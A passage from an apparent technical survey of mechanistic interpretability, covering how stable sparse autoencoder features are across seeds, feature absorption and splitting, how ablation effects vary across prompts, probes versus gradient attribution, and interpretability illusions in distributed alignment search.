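| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The most stable type also reconstructs the activations worst. More training makes TopK SAEs more stable, but about 8 per cent of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

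Unstable features matter less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often, and removing the unstable ones still harmed next-word prediction less. The unstable features of different runs also span nearly the same lower-dimensional subspace, even though the individual directions differ. They reproduced this pattern with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 true features could point in any direction and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly regardless of the seed, while features from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Many sets of directions describe points in a plane about equally well, and which set the SAE learns depends on the seed. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

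### Removing a feature and removing its match

Two features with similar directions can have different effects. Li (2026) tested this on the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs with different seeds, sampled 128 features from each, and paired every sampled feature with its closest match in each of the other four SAEs, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting. For each pair, Li removed the two features separately, by subtracting the feature's contribution from every image patch, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output on 500 new images. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change from removing the sampled feature.

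| Setting | Features per SAE | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |

In an earlier trial on DINOv2's layer 11 with 6,144 features, 41 per cent of pairs passed, so halving the dictionary made removals much more reproducible. No pair passed when Li matched features to SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random. This is a weak control, because a random direction in hundreds of dimensions is almost never close to a learned one. A stronger control used SAEs trained on random noise with the same variances and correlations as real activations, and only one of their 5,120 pairs passed.

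A simple formula shows how closely two features must agree. Let c be the cosine between their decoder directions, ρ the cosine between their values across all patches, and r the overall strength of the second feature's values relative to the first's. The squared difference between what the two removals subtract, as a fraction of the first one's squared size, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ.

For the best possible r, this fraction equals 1 − (cρ)². For the difference to be at most half the size of the first removal, the fraction must be at most 0.25, so cρ must be at least about 0.87. Two features are usually counted as the same if their cosine is at least 0.7, but at a cosine of 0.7 the fraction is at least 0.51, even if the features are always active together. The shares of recurring features in the seed experiments therefore probably overstate how many edits would carry over.

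Li found that this fraction, computed at the edited layer, correctly predicted whether a pair would pass for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. One exception held up on a further set of images. For that pair, the fraction was 0.178 at the edited layer and 0.451 at the output, so the two removals were similar where Li made them, but the later layers amplified the difference.

The second SAE may represent an original feature as a combination of several of its own. Li therefore fitted a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features to each original feature's contribution and removed that sum instead. This raised the number of passes only from 304 to 345 in the worst setting and from 1,790 to 1,852 in the best. Even if two dictionaries span the same subspace, as Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2, their features may be active on different inputs, and the effect of removing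 a feature depends on when it is active.

### Splitting, merging and absorption

A researcher must also choose the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 features. They inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. A feature that lowers the error carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, while one that raises it duplicates something already there. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the 768-feature SAE, including a feature for the phrase "make sure".

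Larger dictionaries also divide the same information differently. A feature in a small SAE often splits into several narrower ones in a larger SAE, but Leask and colleagues found that features can also merge. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and shape, needs two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one and so scores better on sparsity. However, a researcher can remove "blue" and leave "square" in place only with the six-feature dictionary, because removing "blue square" from the other removes the shape as well.

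To see whether real features are compounds of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of its 2,304 features and explained 55 per cent of the variance. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts such as scientists, famous people, German things and words starting with a capital E. These parts resembled the features of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2.

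Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe a less visible failure. Suppose one feature, such as "is the word *short*", occurs only with a more general one, "starts with S". If both directions have length 1 and are at right angles, describing the word *short* with two features requires feature values that sum to 2. A single feature along the diagonal between them reconstructs the activations equally well with a value of only √2, or about 1.4. Because training penalizes the sum of feature values, it tends to fold the general direction into the specific feature and switch the general feature off for that word. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. In their artificial data with four features, an SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently but showed absorption when one occurred only with another.

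They found the same thing in an SAE with about 16,000 features on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. One feature detects tokens that start with S quite well but stays off for the word *short*, where a feature specific to that word is active instead. Ablating the *short* feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, but this effect vanished when Chanin and colleagues first removed the "starts with S" direction from that feature. Setting the "starts with S" feature to zero on this word therefore changes nothing, because it is already zero, even though the model is using the information that the feature appears to represent. They found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

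Splitting is less troublesome, because whether one feature or two is more useful may depend on the purpose. In another SAE, for example, Chanin and colleagues found separate features for lower-case and upper-case L. To detect splits, they check whether a classifier recognises a letter substantially better when it uses one more SAE feature. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes an SAE that learns hierarchies of features, uses the same test and counts a split when the F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, rises by more than 0.03.

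### Several descriptions from one dictionary

Even a fixed dictionary can describe the same activations in several ways. Consider a layer with three neurons and a dictionary of four directions of equal length:

P = (1, 0, 1), Q = (−1, 0, 1), R = (0, 1, 1), S = (0, −1, 1).

The activation vector (0, 0, 2) equals both P + Q and R + S. Each description has two active features with values of 1 and no reconstruction error, so they score equally on the training objective. Removing P from the first description leaves (−1, 0, 1), but removing it from the second leaves the vector unchanged because P is already off. The effect of removing a feature therefore depends on which description the encoder gives, even when the network, input and dictionary are the same.

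In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove more generally that, for some dictionaries, any sufficiently sparse, continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different features on a non-negligible share of inputs. So even a perfectly stable dictionary would not guarantee stable feature values. The theorem does not show that every trained dictionary has this defect, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiment on Llama, recalculating the feature values changed the result of only a small share of edits.

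Naming the encoder as well as the dictionary settles what P's value is, but not how an edit should change it.

### Dictionaries with random directions

If several dictionaries can describe a layer, the learned directions might hardly matter. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of SAE on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features far more common than others. All four explained 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them common ones.

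They then trained SAEs on real activations while keeping parts of each SAE fixed at random values. They froze the decoder directions in one version and the encoder directions in another. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

One of the tests was causal editing. Take the facts that Paris is in France and that people there speak French. The researcher encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", learns which feature values to copy from the second to the first, and writes the result back into the model. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan and still say that its people speak French. The score is the average of two parts, how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other facts survive. These are the results for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds:

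| Version | Variance explained, layer 12 | Causal editing, layer 12 | Causal editing, layer 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.720 | 0.512 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.728 | 0.509 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.641 | 0.492 |
| Frozen decoder | 43% | 0.562 | 0.492 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a good causal-editing score is not evidence that an SAE has found meaningful features. The table supports this for the soft-frozen version, which does as well as full training. The case is weaker for the fully frozen versions. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would change none of the targeted facts and preserve all the others. At layer 12, the frozen decoder is therefore little better than making no edit, and at layer 19 no version achieves much. Across all the paper's settings, full training was significantly better at causal editing in 20 of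 30 comparisons.

The soft-frozen directions are also less random than they sound. If a direction has a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point, training can give it a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. That leaves a lot of room for learning, since two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. But when Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which leaves a component of about 0.3, the score fell only to 0.681.

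The test also lets the researcher copy many features at once, so a high score shows that some group of features in the dictionary can carry a fact such as the country, which may be true of many dictionaries. It does not show that editing any single feature would have the effect its label suggests.

### When the dictionary is unique

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, think the pessimism about consistency across seeds is premature. They want researchers to report a consistency score, which is the average cosine between the features of two runs after the best one-to-one matching (ignoring signs). With settings chosen to maximise this score, TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M reached 0.80. The average cosine between matched features was about 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most common. Pairs with similar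 directions also received similar automatic descriptions.

In this study TopK was among the most consistent types, but Gerasimov and colleagues found ReLU SAEs more stable, as did Paulo and Belrose. The difference may come from the tuning or the measure, since rare features with poor matches pull down an average. We also cannot tell from an average of 0.80 how many pairs of features are similar enough that removing either one would have nearly the same effect.

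Combining runs can make features more consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, dropped near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary TopK SAE and had fewer unstable features.

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for optimism. A dictionary meets the *spark condition* if no two different combinations of at most k features give the same vector. The dictionary of P, Q, R and S fails it for k = 2. If two SAEs have dictionaries that meet the condition, never use more than k features at a time, and reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of activations without error, their dictionaries must be the same except for the order and scale of the features.

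Neither exception matters for removing a feature. Reordering only changes a feature's index. Doubling the length of its direction halves its value, so removing the feature still subtracts the same contribution. But setting a feature to a specific value, such as 5, depends on the scale, so it needs a convention for the length of the directions.

The theorem's assumptions are hard to meet, however. Real SAEs have reconstruction error, and the theorem uses an enormous set of activations. Its formula gives more than 10³⁶⁰ examples for 16,384 features with 64 active. Fewer examples may also be enough, but the theorem does not guarantee a unique dictionary for any SAE trained in practice.

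Nelson and colleagues weaken the assumptions. They require the dictionary to roughly preserve the length of any combination of the features active on two observed inputs. This rules out cases like P + Q − R − S, where the feature values are far from zero but the vector they produce is exactly zero. If the condition holds and the data contain enough different combinations of features, then the dictionary and the feature values are nearly unique, apart from order and sign. This guarantee applies only to the kind of data used in training. Nelson and colleagues' modified SAE was more stable than a standard TopK SAE and had a lower reconstruction error. Other results rely on sparsity alone. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, proves full and unique recovery in the extreme case where two features are almost never active at once.

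Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of inputs that differ in a few unknown concepts. The method can recover the concepts that vary, up to order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, it cannot separate them.

All these results concern whether the dictionary and its values are unique. They would justify talking about *the* feature for sentiment and its contribution to a given activation vector, but would not by themselves make an edit of that feature well-defined.

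Many researchers do not expect a unique dictionary. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's features as a useful way of dividing up the activation space, and Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. On this view, researchers making a causal claim should name the SAE they used, just as those making a claim about total cholesterol should specify the mixture of LDL and HDL. Song and colleagues reply that even if a decomposition is merely useful, stability makes it more useful, especially when safety claims rest on it. Researchers can check an individual feature's stability by repeating the edit with SAEs trained from other seeds. In Li's experiments, removals carried over to all four other SAEs for 50 of 640 features in the least stable setting and 368 of 640 in the most stable one.

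## One feature edited across many prompts

Once a researcher has chosen an SAE and an editing rule, "remove feature *j*" specifies a single change to the activations on any prompt. The same removal can have different effects on different prompts, because the later layers also respond to everything else in the activation vector. If the effects vary a lot, a claim such as "this feature promotes the answer *France*" will be true of some prompts and false of others.

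### Collecting a feature's effects

Hoang and colleagues tested this in Gemma-2-2B with three SAEs trained on the residual stream after layer 12, each with 65,536 features. They used a ReLU SAE, a TopK SAE, and a Matryoshka Batch TopK SAE, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

For each feature, they collected up to 64 contexts in which it was active. In each context they removed the feature from the SAE's reconstruction and recorded the change in the logits, a vector with one entry per vocabulary token. Removing the feature changes the activations at the edited layer by −z_j d_j, so only the length of the change varies between contexts. If the later layers were linear, the logit changes would also share one direction. But those layers include attention, nonlinear neurons and normalisation, so the direction can change with the context.

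Hoang and colleagues compared two groups of features. One group, the "value-like" features, relates to stable facts. To find this group, they used an algorithm to search for a small set of SAE features that could be used to make the Paris-to-Japan edit described earlier and similar edits for other cities.

"Pointer-like" features relate to operations on whatever the prompt contains. These came from four tasks:

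- repeating the word that followed an earlier copy of a random word sequence;
- giving the label that the prompt attaches to a pair of words;
- applying made-up rules, such as "every storpist is a stopin";
- translating a word after seeing a few examples.

Translation is a mixed case because the model learned the answers in training. A feature counted as pointer-like if it was active at the last token in at least 90 per cent of a task's examples, and about as often within nearly all of the task's prompt templates.

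Removing these features as a group usually damaged performance. Removing nine features of the TopK SAE reduced accuracy on the label task from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6 per cent on average. The smallest effect came from removing five ReLU features for copying, which left accuracy at 95.7 per cent, compared with 98.3 per cent for the controls. Because the features were removed together, these tests don't show that each one matters.

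### The shapes of the effects

To compare directions, Hoang and colleagues scaled every logit change to length 1. If the average cosine between the changes in pairs of contexts was at least 0.8, they classed the feature's effects as a single direction. Otherwise they looked for patterns such as effects that pointed both ways along one line, a few separate clusters, or effects that mostly fitted within a space of up to eight dimensions. They also checked for a steady average effect with low-dimensional variation around it. They called effects "diffuse" if they spread over many dimensions and "undefined" if they fitted none of the categories.

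The table gives the results for features with at least eight usable contexts.

| Shape of effects | Pointer-like, all SAEs (239) | Value-like, ReLU (7,715) | Value-like, TopK (1,167) | Value-like, Matryoshka (1,750) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single direction | 1.3% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Low-dimensional | 1.3% | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% |
| Two-way or clustered | 0% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Diffuse | 31.0% | 24.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% |
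| Undefined | 66.5% | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% |

Only 25 of the 10,632 value-like features and 3 of the 239 pointer-like features had a single output direction. The 239 include some features more than once because a few served several tasks. Value-like features had low-dimensional effects much more often than pointer-like ones. Part of that difference may come from how Hoang and colleagues chose the two groups. They selected 12,900 value-like features from the ReLU SAE, a fifth of its dictionary, but required pointer-like features to be active on almost every example of a task. The experiment covers only one layer of one model.

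The threshold of 0.8 is strict. Suppose each effect has a part that is the same in every context and a part specific to that context, with all these parts at right angles to each other. The cosine between two effects is then the shared part's fraction of the squared length. If a feature lowers "France" equally in every context but 40 per cent of its squared effect falls on different words each time, it scores 0.6 and fails, even though it is perfectly reliable for someone who cares only about "France".

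### Why a copying feature has no fixed output direction

A simple model shows how one operation can produce a diffuse set of effects. Let z be the value of a feature that makes the network copy a word, and let x_w be 1 for the word to be copied and 0 for all others. The later layers compute

logit of word w = z · x_w.

If z is 2, removing the feature lowers the logit of "apple" by 2 on a prompt where the answer is "apple", and the logit of "car" by 2 where the answer is "car". These changes are perpendicular, so 50 different answers give 50 perpendicular directions, and no subspace with fewer than 50 dimensions contains them all. The mechanism is the same every time, though, and a researcher who measures the logit of *the word that should be copied* will find an effect of −2 on every prompt.

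Hoang and colleagues explain their pointer-like results this way, but they did not measure whether each feature acted on the correct answer to each prompt. The group removals offer some support for the explanation, since removing the same nine features caused errors on prompts with many different answers.

A value-like feature can also affect several words. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a feature for France might favour other countries in one sentence and other languages in another, depending on the grammar. Such effects would span a few directions instead of one.

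### Interaction or ambiguity?

A feature can have well-defined interventions even if its effect depends on the prompt. Many causes interact. For example, striking a match lights it in air but not in a vacuum, yet the instruction "strike the match" is unambiguous. In the copying model, the feature and the word to be copied interact because the equation multiplies them.

Repeating an intervention with everything else held fixed distinguishes an interaction from an ambiguity. Even for a single patient, the risk after "set total cholesterol to medium" depends on whether LDL or HDL changed. By contrast, removing an SAE feature under a fixed convention always gives the same output on the same prompt. The variation Hoang and colleagues found is entirely between contexts, so it is an interaction.

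Ambiguity returns if the coarse model leaves out the context and has only two variables, the feature's value and the output. Rubenstein and colleagues' theory lets a modeller drop a variable that nobody intervenes on and treat its influence as noise. The coarse model then describes the average effect over some population of prompts, and this average can change with the population, as the 0.61 risk for people with medium total cholesterol can. But anyone who writes a prompt sets the context. If choosing the prompt is an allowed intervention, "set the feature to 0" covers many detailed interventions with different outcomes, and the two-variable model is no longer causally consistent.

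A richer model would add the variables that the feature interacts with. The copying feature needs only one extra variable, the word to be copied, but other features may need many more. Low-dimensional effects are encouraging because a few numbers describe the effect in each context, though researchers still have to find out what determines those numbers. If predicting the effect takes the whole activation vector, the model is no longer coarse and has no advantage over running the network. The claim that a feature "interacts with context" is therefore informative only if researchers can name the relevant part of the context and predict the effect on new prompts.

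### Predicting side effects before steering

Researchers would also like to know in advance which features will behave consistently. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict this from statistics that require no intervention. The study covers 300 features in each of four models, GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Duan added each feature's decoder direction at the last token of short Wikipedia passages, always with a strength of 1, and measured two things:

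- *Stability* is the average cosine, ignoring sign, between the logit change in each passage and the feature's average logit change.
- *Collateral spread* is the number of features in a later layer that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the logit change.

The predictors included how close a feature's decoder direction is to others in the dictionary ("crowding"), which features tend to be active with it, and how the decoder direction would change the logits if it went straight to the output. Duan fitted a regression to some features and tested it on the rest. The rank correlation between predicted and measured values, averaged over eight measures, was higher than for predictions based on how often a feature fires, by 0.39 in GPT-2, 0.42 in Pythia, 0.19 in Gemma and 0.45 in Llama.

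The best single predictor of collateral spread varied by model. It was crowding in GPT-2, the length of the encoder direction in Gemma, and the direct effect on the logits in Pythia and Llama. Duan concludes that the method carries over from one model to another but that no particular predictor does.

In a more practical test, Duan ranked features that were not used to fit the regression, then steered on new passages with those predicted to be clean and those predicted to be messy. Each group had 25 to 32 features.

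| Model | Stability, clean | Stability, messy | Collateral, clean | Collateral, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The clean group did significantly better on both stability and collateral spread in GPT-2, only on stability in Pythia, and only on collateral spread in Gemma and Llama. The difference in Gemma was tiny, and the two groups there also differed slightly in the overall size of their effects. Repeating the Llama experiment with dictionaries four times as large preserved most of the predictive gain but made the benefit of screening less stable.

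Screening affected stability less than the choice of model did. If a fraction s of each effect's squared length is common to all contexts, the cosine with the average effect is about √s. A stability of 0.2 then corresponds to a shared fraction of about 4 per cent, and Hoang and colleagues' threshold of 0.8 corresponds to a stability of about 0.89. By this rough conversion, even the features Duan predicted to be clean in Gemma and Llama had very little effect in common across passages. However, the two studies are not directly comparable, because Duan also steered in passages where the feature was inactive.

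### Choosing features by when they fire

Researchers often rank features by how strongly their values correlate with some behaviour on ordinary prompts, then steer or ablate the top ones. Guo and colleagues point out that this ranking is based on observations rather than interventions, so a high rank does not guarantee that editing the feature will have a large effect.

The earlier "Turkish" example comes from a statistical test of feature importance that accounts for correlations between features. The test selected 39 features in Gemma-2-9B as important for naming a country's language. Guo and colleagues ablated the top-ranked and 23rd-ranked features on three prompts and recorded the probability of the correct answer.

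| Country and answer | Unedited | Top-ranked feature ablated | 23rd-ranked feature ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, "Turkish" | 0.349 | 0.353 | 0.403 |
| Lebanon, "Arabic" | 0.448 | 0.448 | 0.462 |
| Italy, "Italian" | 0.622 | 0.621 | 0.629 |

The 23rd-ranked feature lowered the probability of the correct answer on all three prompts, but by about seven times as much for Turkey as for Italy. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that admitted only cases favourable to their method. The example therefore illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

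### Directions that ordinary prompts never vary

A ranking based on ordinary prompts can fail even if the analyst makes no statistical mistakes. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the available prompts put them in only two states, (0, 0) with output 0 and (1, 1) with output 2. Many functions fit these observations.

| Later layers compute | Output at (0, 0) | Output at (1, 1) | Effect of adding 1 to n₁ alone |
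|---|---|---|---|
| n₁ + n₂ | 0 | 2 | +1 |
| 2n₁ | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| 2n₂ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −n₁ + 3n₂ | 0 | 2 | −1 |

The two neurons always rise together across the prompts, so the observations don't show what happens when one rises without the other. Any correlation, rank test or regression computed from these observations has the same value for all four functions, so these statistics can't reveal even the sign of the edit's effect.

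Guo and colleagues' proof generalises this construction. Given any function that fits the data, one can add a linear term that is zero along every direction in which the observed activations differ. The new function fits equally well, but depending on the term chosen, it can assign any value to the effect of an edit that moves activations outside the span of those directions. An analyst could avoid this conclusion only by ruling out some of these functions in advance, for example by assuming that the output does not depend on n₂.

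In their own evaluation, nearly every edit moved activations outside the span of the differences observed between prompts. They compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, which gave groups of at most 11 prompts. Differences among 11 prompts span at most 10 dimensions, while the activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions at each token. About 99.9 per cent of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside the observed span.

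More prompts would span more directions, so the network may still vary along directions missing from a small sample. But if two neurons always vary together on ordinary inputs, no number of ordinary prompts will separate their effects. A researcher with the weights can separate them using the gradient.

### Three sources of error in a linear probe

A correlation ranks features but does not predict how much an edit will change the output. To get such a prediction, one can multiply the slope of a linear probe by the size of the edit. Guo and colleagues compare this with the edit's *intervention attribution*,

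α = average over prompts of Δ · ∇F,

where Δ is the change the edit makes to the activations and ∇F is the gradient of the output. They prove that the gap between the two has exactly three parts:

probe's prediction − α = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance.

The Stein residual arises because a line fitted across prompts can have a different slope from the function. For example, suppose the output is x³, and x is −1 on half of the prompts and 1 on the other half. The line through the two points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at each point. A small edit to x therefore has three times the effect that the probe predicts.

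The omitted-variable term arises when the probe's slope for one variable includes another variable's influence. If two neurons are always equal and the output copies the second, a probe on the first has a slope of 1, even though changing the first neuron alone has no effect on the output. The term also covers edits at tokens that the probe does not read.

The edit-gradient covariance matters for ablation because ablation removes more from prompts where the feature is more active. Suppose the output is x²/4, and x is 0 or 2 equally often. On average, ablation lowers x by 1 and the gradient is ½, so the product of the averages is −½. But ablation changes x only when x = 2, where the gradient is 1, so the attribution is the average of 0 and −2, which is −1.

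In this last example, the probe happens to be right about the full ablation. Setting x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half the prompts and leaves it at 0 on the rest, an average change of −½. The gradient overstates the change because the curve flattens as x approaches 0. Experiments are needed to determine how far an attribution can be trusted for edits of this size.

Depending on the model, the covariance exceeded the product of the averages in 17 to 52 per cent of the ablations Guo and colleagues analysed, and including it reversed the predicted sign in 4 to 26 per cent. So even the average effect of an ablation depends on whether the feature is most active on the prompts where the model is most sensitive to it.

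### Gradients and probes against real edits

Guo and colleagues tested both kinds of prediction on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using eleven tasks such as recalling capitals and adding numbers. For features they chose for their large probe slopes, the slopes were typically more than 100 times larger than the model's response to a small steering edit, while attribution matched that response almost exactly.

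In the sign test described earlier, the probe did worse than a coin toss on single-feature ablations. This happened because it read the feature only at the last token, while the ablation removed the feature at every token except the first. If the feature was inactive at the last token, the probe predicted no change, which Guo and colleagues counted as an error.

They also tried probes that average the feature over all tokens. These almost never missed an edit completely, but compared with the attribution, their predictions were several times too large and had the opposite sign for 16 to 54 per cent of features. The sign test's result (91–97 per cent for gradients against 17–35 per cent for probes) therefore makes probes in general look weaker than they are, though the better probes were still unreliable.

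Gradient attribution became less accurate as the edits grew. When steering changed a feature by as much as its largest observed value, the attribution nearly always had the correct sign. At five times that strength, it differed from the measured response by more than half for most features.

The same pattern held for choosing which feature to edit. Guo and colleagues checked how often each ranking put the feature with the strongest steering response first, across the 28 combinations of model and task that had at least two candidate features. Choosing at random would pick that feature in about 3 of the 28.

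| Steering strength | Ranked by attribution | Ranked by importance test | Ranked by probe slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation of the feature's reading | 28 | 4 | 2 |
| Largest observed value | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Five times the largest value | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Attribution and the steering responses came from the same prompts here, which favours attribution. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues chose sets of up to ten features on some prompts and ablated them on others. Attribution picked sets with larger average effects than correlation, rank tests or probe slopes in all 28 combinations of model and task tested. It beat the importance test in 23 of the 28, but its average advantage was statistically uncertain. The test counted any change in the correct answer's log-probability, up or down, so a larger effect is not necessarily more useful.

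### When the true features are known

In a real model, a feature that has no effect on a prompt may be irrelevant to the behaviour, or the SAE may have failed to activate it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* separates these possibilities with a toy network that compresses 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. A good SAE with 128 features had a close match in direction for all 22, but two of the matches never activated when the true feature was present. Each of these two true features pointed in the opposite direction to another feature, and the SAE had learned one direction for the pair. Its ReLU let that direction activate only for the opposite feature. Steering backwards along the direction still produced the missed feature strongly.

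In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of the 22 best matches never activated, but most of those 17 also matched poorly in direction. When this SAE was retrained under stricter numerical controls, 18 features had good matches, and 3 of those matches never activated. These rates come from synthetic data and one training run per SAE. In a first check on GPT-2-small, only 7 of 83 concepts had passable matches, and one of those matches never activated.

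## Interventions that work by joining unrelated directions

An SAE learns its features from activations alone, and researchers check the features' effects afterwards. Researchers can also start from the effects, by guessing which algorithm a network uses and then looking for a part of the activations where an edit changes the output as changing one of the algorithm's variables would. This search can succeed even if the network has no such variable, because a single edit can take its signal from one direction in the activation space and change the output through another.

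### Distributed alignment search

The usual method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and several co-authors introduced. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, set out the procedure in general form. Researchers often apply it to sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a book to", which a language model should continue with "Mary". They call this task indirect object identification. The search has five steps:

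1. Choose an algorithm. One candidate records whether the repeated name (John) came first or second in the opening sentence, then outputs the name in the other position.
2. Choose a place in the network, such as the residual stream at the last token after a certain layer, and decide how many coordinates should represent the variable. One may be enough here, since the variable has only two values.
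3. Run the network on a base input and a source input. Use an alignment map to express both activation vectors in new coordinates, copy the chosen coordinate from the source to the base, convert the result back into activations, and let the network finish.
4. Work out what the algorithm would output after the same swap. Suppose the source is "John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a book to", where the repeated name came first. Copying "first" into the base run makes the algorithm output the second name in the base sentence, which is John.
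5. Adjust the alignment map by gradient descent, over many pairs of inputs, until the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.

The score is the interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

In its original form, DAS only considers rotations as alignment maps. If one coordinate represents the variable and v is its direction, with length 1, the swap is

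h′ = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v.

The swap uses the same direction v to read the value and to write it. DAS only compares outputs, so a high score shows that the swap has the predicted effect. Researchers disagree about whether it also shows that the network uses v to carry the variable.

### An inert direction paired with a dormant one

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that it doesn't. Its simplest example is a network with one input x and three hidden neurons, whose activations are (x, 0, x). The output is 2h₂ + h₃, so the network returns x. h₁ is inert because it varies with the input but has no connection to the output. h₂ is dormant because it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. Only h₃ carries x to the output. The table shows the effect of copying different parts of the hidden state from a run with x =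 5 into a run with x = 1.

| Part copied | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last swap works as well as copying h₃, although it does not change h₃. The two runs differ along (1, 1, 0)/√2 because h₁ differs. The swap adds that difference along the same direction, which raises h₂ from 0 to 2. Copying h₁ or h₂ alone has no effect.

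Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small. Earlier work on indirect object identification had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name into the residual stream, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 read it. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads and contributes almost nothing to the task. Its 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream with 768 coordinates, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space are inert.

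They used DAS to find one direction in this MLP block and one in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, on a scale where 100 per cent means the preference disappears on average.

| Part copied | Reduction in preference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
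| The same direction without its inert part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its inert part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its inert part, and copying the whole MLP layer slightly *strengthens* the model's original answer. The residual-stream direction behaves much more like a genuine feature. It has a cosine of about 0.78 with the direction the name-reading heads are most sensitive to. No direction in the residual stream is strictly inert, so here Makelov and colleagues counted anything the three main name-reading heads do not respond to as inert.

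Overfitting does not explain the MLP result, because the test sentences had different names, objects, places and templates from the training sentences. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP block's weights with random numbers.

Makelov and colleagues found similar directions for facts in GPT2-XL. Swapping the activation along one of them in an MLP layer could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the swap failed without the direction's inert part, and copying the whole layer had a negligible effect. This may explain why ROME, a method that changes a fact by making a small edit to an MLP block's weights, works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact, as other researchers had noticed. Makelov and colleagues show that ROME's edits are often close to an intervention along a single direction, which also depends almost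 entirely on an inert component.

### Is the effect an illusion?

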